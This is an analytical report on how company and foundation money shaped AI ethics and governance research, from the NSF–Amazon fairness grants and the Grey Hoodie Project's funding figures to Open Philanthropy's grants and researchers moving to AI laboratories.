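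NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* later explained that questions about real data and systems would let technology companies apply the results quickly. That helps people harmed by biased software, but it also fits Ochigame's claim that firms prefer research on technical adjustments. But NSF might have written much the same call without Amazon. It cited 2017 and 2018 reports that already identified fairness as a research priority, and its computing directorate exists to fund computing research.

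AIwire (2019) reported that the rules did little to reassure sceptics, who thought Amazon, Facebook and Google had too much influence over standards for fair AI. The programme continued, and Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon...* lists 13 more projects in 2022, on subjects such as biased algorithms and more accessible speech recognition. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the published budgets include only NSF's share, so outsiders can't easily add up Amazon's contribution.

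### Direct awards and sponsored conferences

In its call, the NSF also referred applicants to the Amazon Research Awards, a separate source of money for fairness research whose winners Amazon chose itself. Google, which made similar grants, told Williams that it paid for "discrete pieces of research, not to shape academics' subsequent scholarship", and that recipients often published work it disagreed with. But Abdalla and Abdalla cite a former employee in Google's policy and public relations department who described deliberately using a professor to influence policy.

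Conference sponsors usually have the least say over research. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* examined the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021. Six of the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. NSF, the only non-corporate donor among the most frequent and generous, typically gave $15,000 to $25,000. A company that paid $50,000 or more to a 2021 conference on human-computer interaction could get 34 benefits. Benefits for top sponsors at such events include private meeting rooms and lists of attendees who want jobs.

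Those benefits suggest that companies sponsor conferences largely to recruit. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who replied to the Princeton post, said that conferences mostly spend sponsors' money on extras such as student travel. At the conferences he had helped run, registration fees covered all the core costs, so the events could have continued without sponsors.

The conferences most relevant to AI governance relied on the same companies for sponsorship. Abdalla and Abdalla found that Google had sponsored FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in each of its first three years, and that Microsoft and Facebook had each sponsored it in two of them. FAccT still published the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which Google had objected to.

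Company ties among workshop organisers are stronger evidence of company influence than conference sponsorship, because organisers choose speakers and topics. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had at least one organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception was about finance, and its organisers included the heads of AI at four big banks. But Abdalla and Abdalla do not compare these workshops with others at NeurIPS, where company researchers were common in every subject.

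### The *New Statesman* investigations

The British magazine *New Statesman* spent two months in 2019 tracing company funding for AI ethics research in Britain. Its reporters sent freedom-of-information requests to universities and found that Google had spent millions of pounds at British universities over five years, including at least £17 million at Oxford.

The Oxford figure covers every subject, and much of the money went to technical research. It is therefore the most Google could have spent there on AI ethics, and the true amount is probably far lower. The Oxford Internet Institute, which did much of the university's work on ethics, refused to say how much each of its Google grants was worth, although many other organisations had answered the same question.

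A grant's title can also make it sound more important than it is. The institute's website described one Google grant as covering the "underlying ethical and legal principles" of auditing automated decisions. When Williams asked, the institute said the money had let it hold a workshop inside Google.

Oxford confirmed that in five years it had not rejected any grant offer from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft. This shows that Oxford was willing to take their money, but the companies may have offered only grants it was likely to accept.

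Williams also describes an earlier attempt to measure Google's influence, which produced a larger count. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a US pressure group, said it had found 329 papers published since 2005 on policy questions of interest to Google that the company had funded in some way. It later emerged that the group had taken money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, and Google used this to question the group's work. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that in doing so, Google accepted the principle that a company's money can bias research.

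A second *New Statesman* investigation, in 2021, looked at the European Union. Its main finding, according to DataEthics.eu's *Time to Call out Big Tech's Political Soft Power*, was that six leading academic institutes had taken tens of millions of pounds from Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft in five years. The money supported research on issues close to the companies' businesses, including privacy, data protection, competition and AI ethics. Like Oxford's £17 million, the total is therefore a poor measure of spending on AI governance.

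The Tech Transparency Project, an offshoot of the Campaign for Accountability, reported that Google had paid at least €9 million to help set up the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, and that Google's policy executives had helped steer the research priorities of the European groups the company funded. If that is true, Google had more influence in Berlin than Facebook admitted to having in Munich. But the Tech Transparency Project is a committed opponent of Google, and the Berlin institute opened in 2011, before AI governance was much of a field.

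### The tobacco comparison

In the final version of *The Grey Hoodie Project*, published in 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla identified four aims behind the tobacco industry's funding of universities and asked whether technology companies' funding could serve the same aims.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare Google's announcements of how many papers on responsible AI it had published with the tobacco companies' efforts to look responsible. The companies' Council for Tobacco Research boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, and jurors in a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities it had supported.

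Tobacco companies also tried to influence universities' decisions. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The closest parallel in AI is much weaker. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, got about a third of its money from industry and said little about its funders' ethical problems, but Abdalla and Abdalla accept that this may have had other causes.

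The tobacco council tried to influence researchers' questions by funding basic cancer science and work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Its lawyers rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. Philip Morris also sought sympathetic academics, looking for European scientists without tobacco ties who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. There is fairly good evidence that technology companies have sought sympathetic academics too. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reports that a leaked document showed in October 2020 that Google planned to use "academic allies" against European plans to increase competition in digital advertising. Google's plan concerned competition policy, however, and does not show that the company made grants for AI ethics with the same purpose.

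### What the 58% figure counts

The study's best-known figure is that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". To calculate it, Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto and recorded whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies. The last column of the table uses all professors in a group, including those whose funding the researchers could not establish.

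| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, of those known | Funded, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

The 58% is therefore 19 of 33 professors. If none of the 16 professors with unknown funding had taken company money, the true share would be 39%, and if all had, it would be 71%.

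"AI ethics faculty" is a loose label here. It covers anyone with at least one paper on ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020, and any award counted, whatever its subject or date. A professor who won a Microsoft prize for database research in 2005 and co-wrote one fairness paper in 2018 would be among the 19. The sample covers only computer science departments, so it excludes the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who wrote much of the literature.

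Professors who had written on ethics were no more likely to have company funding than AI professors in general, at 58% for both groups. Companies were evidently funding AI research of every kind, and nothing in these figures suggests that they singled out potential critics. Even so, a professor who depends on Google to fund technical research may hesitate to attack Google in a paper on ethics.

Adding past jobs, internships and student fellowships raises the number with financial ties to 32 of the 33. The same method gives 125 of 148, or 84%, for all computer science professors. Princeton CITP's statement that 84% of computer science professors receive industry funding probably comes from this figure. If so, the statement treats past ties, even a summer internship decades ago, as current funding, and it omits the 119 professors whose histories are unknown. Including them in the total lowers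 the share to 47%.

Abdalla and Abdalla also searched *Nature* and *Science* for opinion pieces on AI's effects on society. Of the 17 they found, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies. This is a weak measure of influence, because a piece counted even if only one of several co-authors had a tie.

In "The Grey Hoodie Project," Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla do not allege intent by technology companies because, they say, they cannot prove it. Historians know what tobacco executives wanted because lawsuits forced the industry to release its internal papers, but no court has forced a similar release about AI funding. The brothers also concede that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, have probably done more good than harm. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had interned at Google and received money from the Vector Institute.

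He told Williams that one conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". That seems unfair on the question of intent, though the tobacco comparison does invite the reaction. The brothers say they chose the comparison partly to provoke an instinctive dislike of company funding.

### How money changes questions without instructions

A sponsor's money may make a study's results more favourable to the sponsor. It may also change which studies exist, which can happen even if every published result is correct. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* calls the effect on results the "funding effect" and treats shifts in research agendas separately.

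The fullest evidence on research agendas comes from health. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research topics. Nineteen compared topics by funder and found that companies favoured questions about things they could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed that firms promoted topics that helped their legal and political positions. The other ten drew on surveys and interviews with researchers. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of alcohol industry funding, cites Fabbri's work for the finding that industry money can move entire fields toward topics that serve commercial interests.

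Food research shows that industry funding can shift attention without bad science. Fabbri and colleagues also examined projects sponsored by food companies. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of these projects dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. Both may contribute to obesity, so all of the projects could be sound. But someone who read them all would think about exercise much more than about diet.

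The same thing could happen in AI. Suppose five researchers measure bias in hiring software and another five ask whether employers should use such software at all. A company funds three of those who measure bias, and each grant pays for two doctoral students, who take up their supervisor's subject. Eleven people now measure bias and five study the other question, so the share measuring bias has risen from 50% to 69% without anyone changing subject or receiving an instruction. If two of the remaining five then rewrite their proposals to suit the company, the share reaches 81%.

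Sponsors also sometimes seem to change researchers' views. AlgorithmWatch's *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics* describes the American traffic researcher Miller McClintock, who led an institute funded by the carmaker Studebaker. He had favoured limiting cars but came to argue for more and larger roads, though Studebaker probably never interfered in his research.

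Researchers disagree about whether company money skews academic work. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found no significant effect on academic agendas, and that both sides relied on surveys, interviews and case studies. Researchers may not notice what influences them, which is also a problem for *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of alcohol researchers' views on the subject. Fabbri's comparisons of topics avoid this problem, but they can't show whether a company changed someone's topic or funded someone who had already chosen it.

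### Does the health evidence apply to AI?

Facebook and Amazon paid for research on fairness, a known problem with their products, whereas the tobacco council avoided research on the harm its members' products did. The two companies' grants were more like a tobacco company funding research on better filters. If company money distorted AI research, it probably did so by favouring some remedies over others.

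Dietterich pointed out that taxes are the largest source of funding for university research in the United States. He also thought companies had hired so many professors that academics might be setting the companies' research agenda, instead of the reverse. That may be true of technical questions, such as how to make models more reliable, where universities and companies largely agree on what matters. Dietterich made an exception for questions about power and the social effects of AI, on which he wanted universities to counterbalance industry.

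AI researchers often depend on companies for access as well as money, whereas a cancer researcher can study smokers without a tobacco company's permission. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, describes a later dispute over a study of Facebook's algorithm conducted with Facebook's help. Critics said the company had altered the algorithm during the study. The researchers stood by their results but acknowledged that a different change to the algorithm might have produced different results.

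### Disclosure, peer review and unrestricted gifts

Disclosure, which defenders of company funding often say is enough, lets readers treat a paper with more caution but does not reveal studies that nobody proposed. It is also incomplete in practice. Abdalla and Abdalla looked for the funding of 267 professors and could not establish it for 118 of them (44%).

Peer review has a similar limit because referees can assess only the papers that people write and submit. Medical journals had referees throughout the years of tobacco funding. NSF's use of reviewers to choose projects was a better safeguard because it kept Amazon from picking the winners. But the reviewers had to judge proposals against a call for computational work, so they could not correct for the call's limits.

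Unrestricted gifts involve no call for proposals but, as with DeepMind's grants, the company still chooses the recipient and can decide not to fund it again. Williams recalls that in 2017 a Google-funded think tank in Washington parted with a team of researchers after one of its senior staff published a post praising the European Union's decision to fine Google. The post had allegedly angered Eric Schmidt, a senior figure at the company. Researchers elsewhere could learn from this, without being warned, that angering a funder is risky.

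Some critics want universities to be more independent of company money. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, whom Williams quotes, argued that a university abandons its central role when it takes a firm's money to study the ethics of that firm's core business. Abdalla and Abdalla think researchers who study technology's effects on society should be financially independent of the companies, while technical researchers could keep taking their money. Mohamed Abdalla has also suggested a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities. He was not optimistic, because the first university to refuse direct grants would lose money while its rivals kept theirs.

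The NSF programme came fairly close to such a body, but it involved only one company and one subject. A pooled fund with no fixed subject would deal with more of the problem, though companies would have less reason to contribute.

### AI Now as a counterexample

The AI Now Institute took money from DeepMind and another technology company and still became one of the industry's harshest critics. In 2019 it called on governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive settings until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate rules were in place. It also wanted regulators to ban emotion-reading software in important decisions. Ochigame expects company-funded research to avoid proposing restrictions like these.

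AI Now's record shows that company funding does not always silence criticism. It is weaker evidence against the argument about selection, because the institute was unusually well protected. Foundations also supported it, so it could afford to lose a corporate donor. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, had worked at Microsoft and Google and were well known before most of the grants arrived. A doctoral student with one sponsor would have less protection.

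Whittaker herself came to see company funding as a danger. In Princeton CITP's summary of her argument, companies fund favourable research to quieten critics and fend off regulation, which deprives the public of knowledge it needs about AI's harms. AI Now later stopped taking corporate donations. Its experience suggests that an established critic can accept company money without softening its criticism, but may eventually decide the money isn't worth taking.

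### Grants after 2022

In September 2023 Google started the Digital Futures Project with $20 million from its charitable arm, Google.org. *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI* (Gosselink, 2023) lists ten initial recipients, including the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Center for a New American Security. Only one, MIT's Work of the Future, was a university programme. Most of the others were policy organisations that write for governments, whereas NSF and Amazon had supported computer scientists.

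The subjects also changed, with Google asking how AI would affect global security and jobs, how governments could use it to raise productivity, and which governance structures would "best promote responsible AI innovation". Global security can include catastrophic risk, which neither the Munich announcement nor the NSF call had mentioned. But the governance question rests on the premise that innovation should go ahead, so a think tank that wanted to argue for a pause would have had to reject that premise. Grants of this kind also funded organizations closer to lawmakers while those lawmakers were considering rules for Google's products.

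A month later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that summer, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The money came from the companies and from philanthropists, including Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund would support independent research mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, including ways to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

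## How far company money filled the gap left by independent funders

Companies and philanthropists started paying for AI governance research at almost the same time. The Partnership on AI launched in September 2016, the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund in January 2017, and DeepMind Ethics & Society that October. This timing makes it hard to argue that companies funded AI ethics because nobody else would. The argument is weaker still for catastrophic risk, because the main academic centres working on it grew with money from foundations and rich individuals.

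### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* gives the Fund's initial funding as $27 million. Etulain, Barry and Horváth put it at $26 million in a 2022 evaluation for the Miami Foundation, which managed the Fund's finances: $10 million from Reid Hoffman, $10 million from Pierre Omidyar's Luminate, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation. By their figures, 77% of the money came from two fortunes made in technology.

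The Fund's first grants, worth $7.6 million, focused on the media, criminal justice and driverless cars. The nine recipients included AI Now, Access Now and Data & Society, a New York institute that studied the hidden human labour in automated systems. By 2022 the Fund had awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, which ran the Fund together, received $14.5 million of it. Another $8.1 million went to organisations that the two centres and the Fund's director found through their own contacts. The Fund held one open competition, in 2019, for grants totalling $750,000, so applicants without connections had little chance of funding.

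Universities received 80% of the Fund's money. Campaign groups received only 5%, or about $1.2 million, but they used it for work that a company selling AI would have little reason to support. The American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against misuse of facial surveillance, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group studied the risk scores that courts use before trial. The Fund also gave early funding to The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies and had raised $25 million by the end of its grant.

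The grantees produced more than 250 publications. Etulain and colleagues sampled 45 of the academic publications and found that a third had at least 100 citations and 31% had five or fewer. One grantee in four linked its work to a change in policy or company practice, such as a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts. Most of these claims came from the grantees themselves, and many other groups were campaigning for the same changes. Seven grantees, with 6% of the money, reported no effect beyond the work itself.

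The evaluators described the Fund as a counterweight to industry but accepted that donors could never match what companies spend on AI. The Fund did little to balance company money on catastrophic risk, which hardly appears among its topics. Its closest link to the subject was a $250,000 grant, about 1% of what it awarded. Dafoe reported in 2018 that GovAI worked on this grant with the political scientist Baobao Zhang.

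### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy was much more interested in catastrophic risk. Muehlhauser lists 37 grants that it made at least partly for AI governance between 2015 and 2020. By his rough estimates, 22 went almost entirely to governance, four went partly to it, and in the other 11 it accounted for less than 35%. Only four of the 22 date from before 2018, and 14 date from 2020. Independent grants for the governance of advanced AI were therefore few when PAI and DMES began, but grew quickly in number afterwards.

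Some of the early grants were also small. One paid £323,646 (about $430,000) for Dafoe's research at Oxford on the global politics of advanced AI, according to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund much of Open Philanthropy's giving. A much larger foundation grant, of $30 million over three years, went to OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, and helped pay for governance work as well as technical safety research inside the laboratory.

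In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University a still larger grant, $55 million over five years, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the foundation thought American security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races. The foundation wanted a think tank that would give them better advice, and it trusted CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. It added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, for a total of about $102 million. CSET, also supported by the Hewlett Foundation, grew to more than 50 full-time staff and 120 reports.

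Open Philanthropy, the largest independent funder in the field, listed premature regulation among the risks of its grant to CSET. It feared that the centre might do harm by drawing lawmakers' attention to AI too early, though it expected the centre to be careful. Because an independent funder had this worry too, caution about regulation in a company-funded paper is not enough to show that the money caused that caution, although critics usually attribute it to companies protecting their products.

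Some of the gap had little to do with a lack of money. Muehlhauser illustrates sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether a grant will do good or harm, with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but a foundation may now prefer to spend the money on something else. A company that wants fewer complaints about its hiring software has an easier decision, because it can judge the research by whether the software improves.

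Muehlhauser adds that Open Philanthropy's annual spending in this area depended on staff time and, above all, on the opportunities it found. More company money would not have given the foundation more grantmakers, though it might have produced more researchers worth funding.

### What each side paid

The table gives the larger sums that payers or recipients have disclosed. The Open Philanthropy totals for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and GovAI come from the wiki pages *Future of Humanity Institute* and *Centre for the Governance of AI* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (2015) reports the Leverhulme Trust's grant to Cambridge. The figure for Musk comes from the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). Stanford HAI's *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021) records the cloud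 credits, which let researchers use Amazon's computers for free.

| Payer | Kind | Sum | Years | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, to CSET | Independent | About $102 million | 2019–2025 | AI and national security |
| Open Philanthropy, to FHI | Independent | Over $20 million | To July 2022 | Catastrophic risks of all kinds |
| Open Philanthropy, to GovAI | Independent | Nearly $3 million | To July 2022 | Governance of advanced AI |
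| Open Philanthropy, to OpenAI | Independent | $30 million | Three years from 2017 | Technical safety and governance of advanced AI |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Independent | About $23 million | 2017–2022 | Misinformation, bias, criminal justice |
| Leverhulme Trust, to Cambridge | Independent | About $15 million | Ten years, awarded 2015 | Long-term effects of AI |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Independent | Up to $10 million | From 2019 | Fairness |
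| Elon Musk, through the Future of Life Institute | Founder's gift | $2 million, after an earlier programme | 2018 | Safety of advanced AI |
| Companies and foundations, to PAI | Mixed | $42.9 million | 2017–2022 | Responsible deployment |
| DeepMind, for DMES and its grants | Company | Undisclosed | From 2017 | Mostly responsible deployment |
| AI companies, for other in-house teams | Company | Undisclosed | Throughout | Both |
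| Facebook, to Munich | Company | $7.5 million | Five years from 2019 | AI ethics |
| Amazon, with NSF | Company | Up to $10 million | From 2019 | Fairness |
| IBM, with Notre Dame | Company | $20 million | Ten years from 2020 | Technology ethics |
| Amazon, to Stanford | Company, in kind | $2 million in cloud credits | 2020 | Research across the university |

Several of the grants ran well past 2022, so adding up the rows would be misleading. Spread evenly over seven years, CSET's money comes to about $58 million by the end of 2022. The same method gives roughly $10 million for Leverhulme and $6 million each for Facebook and IBM. Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of general grants to FHI supported AI governance, which reduces that row to $7 million at most. He put governance's share of the OpenAI grant between 35% and 90%, or $10.5 million to $27 million. With these adjustments, the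 independent rows total $122 million to $138 million. The company rows total about $67 million if every dollar given to PAI counts as company money, which overstates the companies' share.

Counting researchers' salaries could easily put companies ahead of independent funders, whose lead is at most $71 million. Assuming a company researcher cost $300,000 a year including overheads, that sum would pay for about 39 researchers over the six years from 2017 to 2022. DeepMind planned to employ around 25 people at DMES alone. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had teams too, so companies probably spent more than independent funders on the field as a whole.

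The comparison also depends heavily on CSET, which accounts for more than 40% of the independent total. Without it, that total falls to between $64 million and $80 million, close to what the companies spent excluding salaries. If CSET is seen as primarily a national security think tank, the field looks much more dependent on company money than Muehlhauser's classification suggests. The table also omits grants from both sides, including most of the other 36 on Muehlhauser's list, for which he gives no sums.

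### AI ethics and policy research at large

Many recipients of company money had at least one other source of funding, which weakens the case that companies were filling a gap. Three of the five outside recipients of DeepMind's money (the AI Now Institute, the Oxford Internet Institute and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre) also received grants from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. The Fund also supported the conference now called FAccT, which Google and Microsoft sponsored, and foundations gave to PAI alongside its member companies.

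Company money may have paid for additional research even when recipients also had independent funding. A second grant may let a centre employ six researchers instead of three. In Amazon's programme with NSF, the company's effect depends on what NSF would have spent without it. If NSF would have spent only its own $10 million, Amazon's contribution doubled the programme and paid for research that would otherwise have waited. If NSF would have found another $10 million for fairness anyway, Amazon added nothing. NSF had already identified fairness as a priority, but agencies have many priorities they can't afford, so it seems likely that Amazon's money paid for some additional research.

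Independent funders also showed no sign of withdrawing as company money arrived. The Fund made grants until 2022, and Open Philanthropy sharply increased its spending. Companies therefore seem to have expanded AI ethics research without driving out other funders.

Companies came closest to filling a gap where the work needed something only they had, such as OpenAI's unreleased models. The Partnership on AI's guidance on data workers likewise needed competing companies to take part, which a foundation could not have arranged by paying salaries.

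Company money did little to fill another gap, in funding for lawsuits, investigative journalism and campaigns against particular products. This work depended on foundations, and even the Fund spent less than a tenth of its money on campaign groups and the media combined. A company could hardly support the ACLU's work on face surveillance while selling facial recognition to the police. Company money was therefore least likely to make up a shortage of funding for the research most likely to lead to a ban.

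### Who paid for research on catastrophic risk

The early years of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) show that this subject did lack money. Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that it had three salaried researchers besides its director and took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Its first large project, for the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Public and academic funders had shaped FHI's agenda well before AI companies could have.

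Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company that did not sell AI. Amlin's money drew researchers towards the company's own question of whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models could cause something like the 2008 financial crisis. Sandberg thought the project useful but "not a natural fit".

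Larger gifts began in 2015. FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme, which Musk had mostly funded. The Future of Life Institute also funded a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The European Research Council gave FHI €2 million for work on uncertainty and precaution. Open Philanthropy gave almost $2 million in 2017, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), and £13.3 million in 2018.

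FHI then had trouble spending its money. Oxford's philosophy faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and from 2020 the faculty barred the institute from recruiting or raising money. Sandberg says a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. FHI closed in April 2024. It would have had the same trouble spending a gift from Google, so after 2018 FHI is a poor example of a centre that needed company money. Sandberg names no AI company among its main funders.

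In its report for 2020, GovAI thanked only one funder it had not named in 2018, the European Research Council. After leaving Oxford, it said that most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy and that it did not accept donations from for-profit organisations. The rule did not cover other ties, and Dafoe chaired GovAI's advisory board while working at DeepMind. To manage the conflict, GovAI asked people to withdraw from decisions in which they had a moderate or strong interest.

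The evidence is thinner for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Jaan Tallinn of Skype founded in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. An early CSER announcement names two individual sponsors, one who worked in finance and another who ran a group of start-up investors. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* reports that CSER had also received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. Neither source is a full list of donors, so they do not rule out a gift from an AI company.

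Much of the money nevertheless came from technology fortunes. Moskovitz made his at Facebook, and Tallinn later became an early investor in Anthropic. Facebook's managers could not have cancelled Open Philanthropy's grant to FHI over a paper they disliked, as they could have with a grant from Facebook itself. But a donor who made a fortune in technology may share the industry's view that AI should go ahead, and one who still owns stock also has a financial interest.

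Companies contributed to research on advanced AI by paying their own staff to write it. GovAI's report for 2020 lists a paper on how AI systems could help people and machines cooperate on problems ranging from driving to arms control. Six of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, but a reader relying on GovAI's funding statement would count the paper as independent research.

Ideas also passed from GovAI to the Partnership on AI (PAI), the companies' shared non-profit. GovAI's proposed "windfall clause" would commit AI developers to share their profits if they ever captured an extremely large part of the world economy. According to GovAI, the proposal inspired PAI's work on shared prosperity. PAI's funders were then paying to develop an idea that independent funders had paid for originally.

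Without company money, FHI and GovAI would probably have done much the same research. Less research would have happened inside the laboratories, where OpenAI tested release policies on its own models and DeepMind ran a technical safety team. There, company money filled a gap in access to the technology rather than a gap in independent funding.

### Researchers who moved to laboratories

By the end of 2020, GovAI's affiliates included at least two people at OpenAI and two at DeepMind. Miles Brundage had gone from Oxford to OpenAI in 2018, and Jan Leike, who had worked on technical safety at FHI, was at OpenAI after a period at DeepMind. They gained early access to models and some say in how their employers used them. They probably earned more than Oxford would have paid, though companies rarely publish individual researchers' salaries.

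Dafoe's departure did the most visible damage. GovAI told supporters in 2021 that DeepMind had offered him a senior job, that Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and that the centre would therefore become an independent non-profit. It had to set up a new organisation, form a board and raise money without its director. Sandberg says instead that GovAI left Oxford to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Both explanations may be true, since GovAI might have replaced Dafoe and stayed if it had been content at Oxford.

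The move did not weaken GovAI for long. When it reopened, GovAI said its research would stay largely the same and that its new freedom would let it do more to bring people into the field. It had already grown from five full-time researchers in 2018 to a core team of nine in 2020, after losing Brundage. Losing well-known researchers causes less displacement than their fame suggests if a centre can replace them.

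The hiring freeze at FHI makes it difficult to blame the laboratories for its loss of researchers. Sandberg attributes the loss of lead researchers and many junior ones to the freeze. FHI also normally hired people for two or three years and offered extensions to only about 30% of them. If laboratories had hired five of ten FHI researchers at random when their contracts ended, only one or two of the five would have been people FHI wanted to keep. Laboratories presumably wanted the best researchers too, so the number might be three, but FHI would have lost the other two anyway.

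Independent institutes competed with companies for the same people. Helen Toner moved from Open Philanthropy to CSET after a period in China as a GovAI affiliate, and at least two other affiliates were working at CSET by 2020. Matheny had worked at FHI. CSET may therefore have taken people from Oxford much as OpenAI did, but its researchers did not need a company's lawyers to approve their papers.

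Some foundations paid to train people for these jobs. Open Philanthropy funded scholarships and the careers service 80,000 Hours, whose listings cover AI governance work. For such funders, a researcher leaving for a laboratory is one of the intended results. GovAI took the same view in its report for 2025, which names Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute as destinations for people leaving its programmes. Independent money was subsidising the companies' recruitment, and a tally of departures would count these moves as displacement even when the funder had wanted them.

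The field can still lose an independent voice when someone leaves a university, as Brundage's later difficulty in publishing at OpenAI suggests. Companies are still hiring academics. Google DeepMind appointed Henry Shevlin, an associate director of the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, as a philosopher from May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. He will work on subjects including machine consciousness and preparation for artificial general intelligence. Dafoe, now a senior director at Google DeepMind, remains a GovAI affiliate.

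### Independent funding in 2025 and 2026

GovAI now receives much more independent money. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, lists grants to GovAI of $1 million in November 2024 and $3.4 million in February 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* adds $2.8 million. These grants total $7.2 million in eight months, more than twice what GovAI had received from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. GovAI took in its largest group of year-long visitors in 2025 and plans a bigger presence in Washington.

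Foundations are also funding responsible deployment again, on a scale close to that of the old Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a pooled fund whose ten founding partners include Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network. In 2026 the fund awarded $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for an open competition. That is a much larger share than the earlier Fund offered to applicants outside its own network. The new fund's subjects include democracy, workers' rights, journalism and education. AI Now and PAI each received $500,000, so foundations are still adding to the companies' money at PAI.

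These grants suggest that the shortage of independent money was temporary, and that foundations could have paid for more of the early research if they had started sooner. Company money may have mattered most in the years before foundations began funding the subject. The grants do not show how much independent money was available in 2016, when few funders had taken up the subject.

An ethics institute that loses one foundation can apply to several others, but GovAI has relied on a single foundation for most of its money. If that foundation changed its priorities, GovAI would have to find another funder quickly, and it could not turn to the AI companies as long as it refuses donations from for-profit organisations.

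## What company-funded research studied, compared with other research

If company money changed what researchers worked on, company-funded work should cover different topics from other work. The main studies measure this only indirectly. Some compare policy documents by type of organisation or papers by their authors' employers, and one sorts technical papers by the funders named in their acknowledgements.

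### Ethics documents from 2016 to 2019

The best evidence on topics from before 2023 comes from policy documents. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compares 112 sets of principles, guidelines and strategies from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. It leaves out academic papers and counts universities and professional associations as NGOs.

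Two people read each document and scored it on 25 topics. A topic got 0 if it was absent, 1 if the document mentioned it in passing and 2 if the document discussed it properly. The readers then met to resolve differences in their scores.

| | Governments | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score per topic (0 to 2) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
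| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
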